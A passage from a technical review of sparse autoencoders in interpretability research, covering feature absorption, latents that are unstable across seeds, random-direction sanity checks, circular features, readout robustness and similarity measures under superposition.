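| Dog latent: encoder and decoder | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Latent values for a cat text | Animal 1, dog 0 | Animal 1, dog 0 |
| Latent values for a dog text | Animal 1, dog 1 | Animal 0, dog 1 |
| Sparsity penalty for a dog text | 2*λ* | 1.41*λ* |

The absorbing solution has the lower loss, although its animal latent does not activate on dogs. Someone who looked only at texts that activate this latent would see nothing wrong, since they all mention animals. The two feature directions are at right angles, so absorption does not require superposition.

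Chanin and others found a real case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words beginning with S but was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word supplied the first-letter information. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but this effect disappeared if they had already removed the first-letter direction from that latent. The Matryoshka SAE counteracts absorption by requiring smaller groups of latents to rebuild the activations on their own. According to Shi and colleagues, it reduced absorption in first-letter tests from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

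An SAE with too few latents has the opposite problem and merges features that often occur together. This is not always a mistake, because the network itself may give related features similar directions, as the experiments on word correlations showed.

### Which latents return with a different seed?

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine between the two decoder directions was at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

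The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. To allow for the difference in activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

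As a group, the unstable directions covered similar subspaces from run to run, so they were not simply noise. For instance, in the earlier four-neuron example, one SAE might find the four neuron axes and another the four Hadamard directions, such as (½, ½, ½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets has absolute value 0.5, so none of the latents would match, even though both sets span the same space.

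In an autoencoder without a nonlinearity, any invertible mixing of the latents reconstructs the input equally well, because the decoder can undo it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that the best solutions share a subspace and that the training procedure selects the coordinates within it. An SAE's sparsity penalty should narrow the choice of coordinates, but evidently does not always determine it.

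Researchers can select latents that are stable across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and used the most reproducible ones to initialise new SAEs, which explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs after brief further training. But reproducible latents can still be wrong. If the loss favours absorption, every run could converge on the same absorbing latents.

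Whether latents from two SAEs count as the same feature also depends on the test for a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test, requiring both the encoder and decoder vectors to match. In the absorption example, the animal latent has the same decoder direction in both SAEs but is active on different texts. Similar overall performance doesn't establish that two SAEs have learned the same features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ten times as much training data raised one SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions only from 0.972 to 0.977, and according to the paper's title, such functional measures do not guarantee reproducible features.

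### SAEs with nearly random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE that scores well has found the right directions. They began with artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity.

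When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all belonging to the most common features.

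This test is demanding because the layer's width was only about 100, which is roughly the minimum given by the earlier formula for sparse search (20 × ln(3,200/20), with the unknown constant set to 1). But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could be found, so the other designs' high explained variance was misleading.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. One had a random decoder that never changed, one had a random encoder that never changed, and one had decoder directions that had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting values. The remaining parts were trained as usual. Their summary of the scores was:

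| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a named property from individual latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE's directions are right. However, a direction of length 1 can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. In the 2,304-dimensional layer used for the main experiments, two random directions typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so a latent in the third kind of restricted SAE could match a real feature far better than chance.

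### What trained SAEs add

Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from controls. Makelov and others used a task in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right name. They checked whether editing a few latents had the same effect as replacing the activation with one from a different sentence. An SAE with a decoder fixed at random values did much worse than trained ones.

Networks trained on chess moves provide another test, because the position on the board is known. Karvonen and others scored how well SAE latents could reconstruct it. The best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised network. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs had recovered much of the information but not all of it.

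Better SAEs can also be much more accurate at detecting a property from one latent, a measure on which the restricted and ordinary SAEs scored almost the same. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes an encoder based on the cosine between the activation and each latent's vector, which raised this accuracy in Qwen3-8B from 0.667 to about 0.81 with almost no change in reconstruction. That gain is several times the gap in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison. Their experiments used other models, though, so it remains unclear how well the new encoder would do with random decoder directions.

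Whether SAEs outperform simple methods depends on the task and the method they are compared with. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs did better than single neurons and principal components at detecting properties and in automatic interpretability tests. But Kantamneni and others found that SAE-based probes did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or the data had shifted, although the probes did better on some individual datasets.

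*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) shows that SAEs appeared to have an advantage over an ordinary probe when their latents were combined across a whole text, but that this advantage shrank once the probe could also use the whole text. A probe is therefore usually the better choice for a property that researchers can name and label. The stronger case for SAEs is that they can suggest properties nobody had thought to look for, which these comparisons do not measure.

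### Features that are not single directions

Some properties may need more than one number. Suppose that a network represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. Two coordinates specify the day. A latent whose encoder vector points at Monday receives the following inputs before its bias:

| Day | Input to the Monday latent |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
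| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

With a bias of −0.7, the latent is active only on Mondays. Seven such latents, one for each day, would look like seven clean features, and examining any one of them would not reveal the circle or the order of the days.

Engels and others found circular representations of days and months in several language models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of an activation with the same part from another prompt had most of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activation. The circle therefore affects the model's answers in the tasks they tested. However, the circle may not be a basic unit, because Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder produced a similar one by compressing twelve correlated features.

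Bhalla and others found that SAEs spread each curved representation they studied in Llama 3.1 8B over far more latents than it had dimensions. Recovering the whole curve therefore requires working out which latents belong together. For days and colours, statistics on which latents were active together identified these groups, while decoder directions were a poor guide. Curved features conflict with the SAE's assumptions but not with superposition itself, since two circles can also overlap.

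### How stable an SAE's readout is

Like any weighted-sum readout, a latent is more stable if its readout vector, here the encoder vector, is short. The ReLU never enlarges a change in the latent's input. The question latent described above has an encoder vector of length 3.41, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can shift it by up to 0.34. The absorbing animal latent is 1.41 times as sensitive as the correct one.

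TopK and JumpReLU add another kind of instability because a small change in their inputs can make their outputs jump. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps one latent, and two latents have inputs of 1.00 and 0.98. If the larger input falls and the smaller rises by slightly more than 0.01 each, the other latent becomes active and the reported feature changes completely.

*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) proves that a code found by sparse search stays sparse under a small change to its input if it has a large enough "encoder gap", a margin that keeps inactive entries from becoming active. The result also allows for small errors in the directions, which matters when researchers have estimated them. It does not cover an SAE's encoder, which computes its code in a single step.

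*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes perturbing the text instead of the activations. It defines an SAE's robustness as how well the correspondence between concepts and latents survives adversarial changes to the input. The test doesn't require a list of true features, but it assumes that editing a few tokens changes the meaning only slightly. This assumption can fail, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

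If the latents change after such an edit, either the network's activation moved a long way or the SAE magnified a small movement. Measuring the distance between the activations before and after the edit would show which happened. The same ambiguity affects Gorton and Lewis's finding that an attack on an image classifier nearly tripled the number of active latents.

### Why networks with the same features can look different

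Researchers often compare two networks by measuring how similar their activations are on the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa et al., 2026) shows that such measures can give low scores to networks with identical features.

In representational similarity analysis, researchers calculate the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs, then correlate the results from two networks. For inputs with feature values *f* and *f*′, the inner product is *f*·*Gf*′, where *G* is the Gram matrix of the network's feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the score is approximately the cosine between the two networks' Gram matrices, flattened into vectors. Centred kernel alignment, another common measure, has the same limit when it uses inner products.

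Rotating a code leaves *G* unchanged and so does not affect the score. Packing the same features along different overlapping directions does. If two networks each represent the same *d* features along independent random directions in *m* neurons, the expected score is about

*m*/(*m* + *d*).

Two networks that represent the same 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons each have a calculated similarity score of only 0.09. By the same calculation, two networks with 5,000 neurons and 10,000 features each score 0.17 if they share only half of their features, so the pair with less in common gets the higher score. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

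The effect should be weaker when both networks learn similar arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues' small classifiers, for example, learned nearly the same geometry when their classes formed a ring. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes unrelated directions and uncorrelated features.

Comparing the features recovered from two networks, rather than their raw activations, should avoid underestimating how similar the networks are. In simulations, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately on each network's activations restored much of the missing similarity, as long as the layer was wide enough for sparse recovery. Liu and colleagues then compared two kinds of pretrained vision model, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of layers, one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

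That last result is weaker evidence of superposition. The researchers trained each pair of SAEs jointly, and part of the loss rewarded latents from one model for reconstructing the activations of the other. The latents also outnumbered the neurons two to one and came from a nonlinear encoder. They might therefore predict better than a linear map from the raw activations even if no features overlapped.

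### From readable to explanatory

Many disagreements about SAEs and probes arise because different tests support different claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels:

| Level | Claim about a feature |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some readout predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations |
| L2, accessibility | A stated kind of readout recovers its value to a stated accuracy |
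| L3, identification | The estimated direction is the network's own, apart from sign and scale |
| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the activation with its reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that it was not fitted to |

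Meeting a higher level does not always mean meeting the lower ones. For example, an SAE could preserve a network's behaviour with latents that cover the right subspace along the wrong directions, which would satisfy L4 but not L3. In an artificial test by Bal, 22 latents in a well-trained SAE had directions that closely matched true features, but two of them were never active when their feature was present, so they could not be used to read it out.

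A successful probe supports a claim at level L1 or L2. Adding noise to the activations and checking whether the probe still works shows how stably it can read the feature, but doesn't raise the level of the claim. Neither result shows that the network uses the feature.

Perturbing activations and measuring the network's output can provide evidence for L5. To reach it, researchers have to show that the perturbation changes the behaviour associated with the feature, by the route they claim, and does so more than suitable control perturbations. An activation plateau alone is not enough because it shows only how far an activation can move before the output changes. The exponents that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured come closer, since they compare particular directions with mixtures of them, but a high exponent does not by itself establish L3.

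Finlayson and colleagues' steering experiment tested an account of basins, not of individual features. It resembles a test of L6 because they used the positions of basins to predict how strongly to steer. A comparable test for features would use estimated directions and their overlaps to predict in advance which new combinations of features the network would confuse and how large a perturbation would cause each error.
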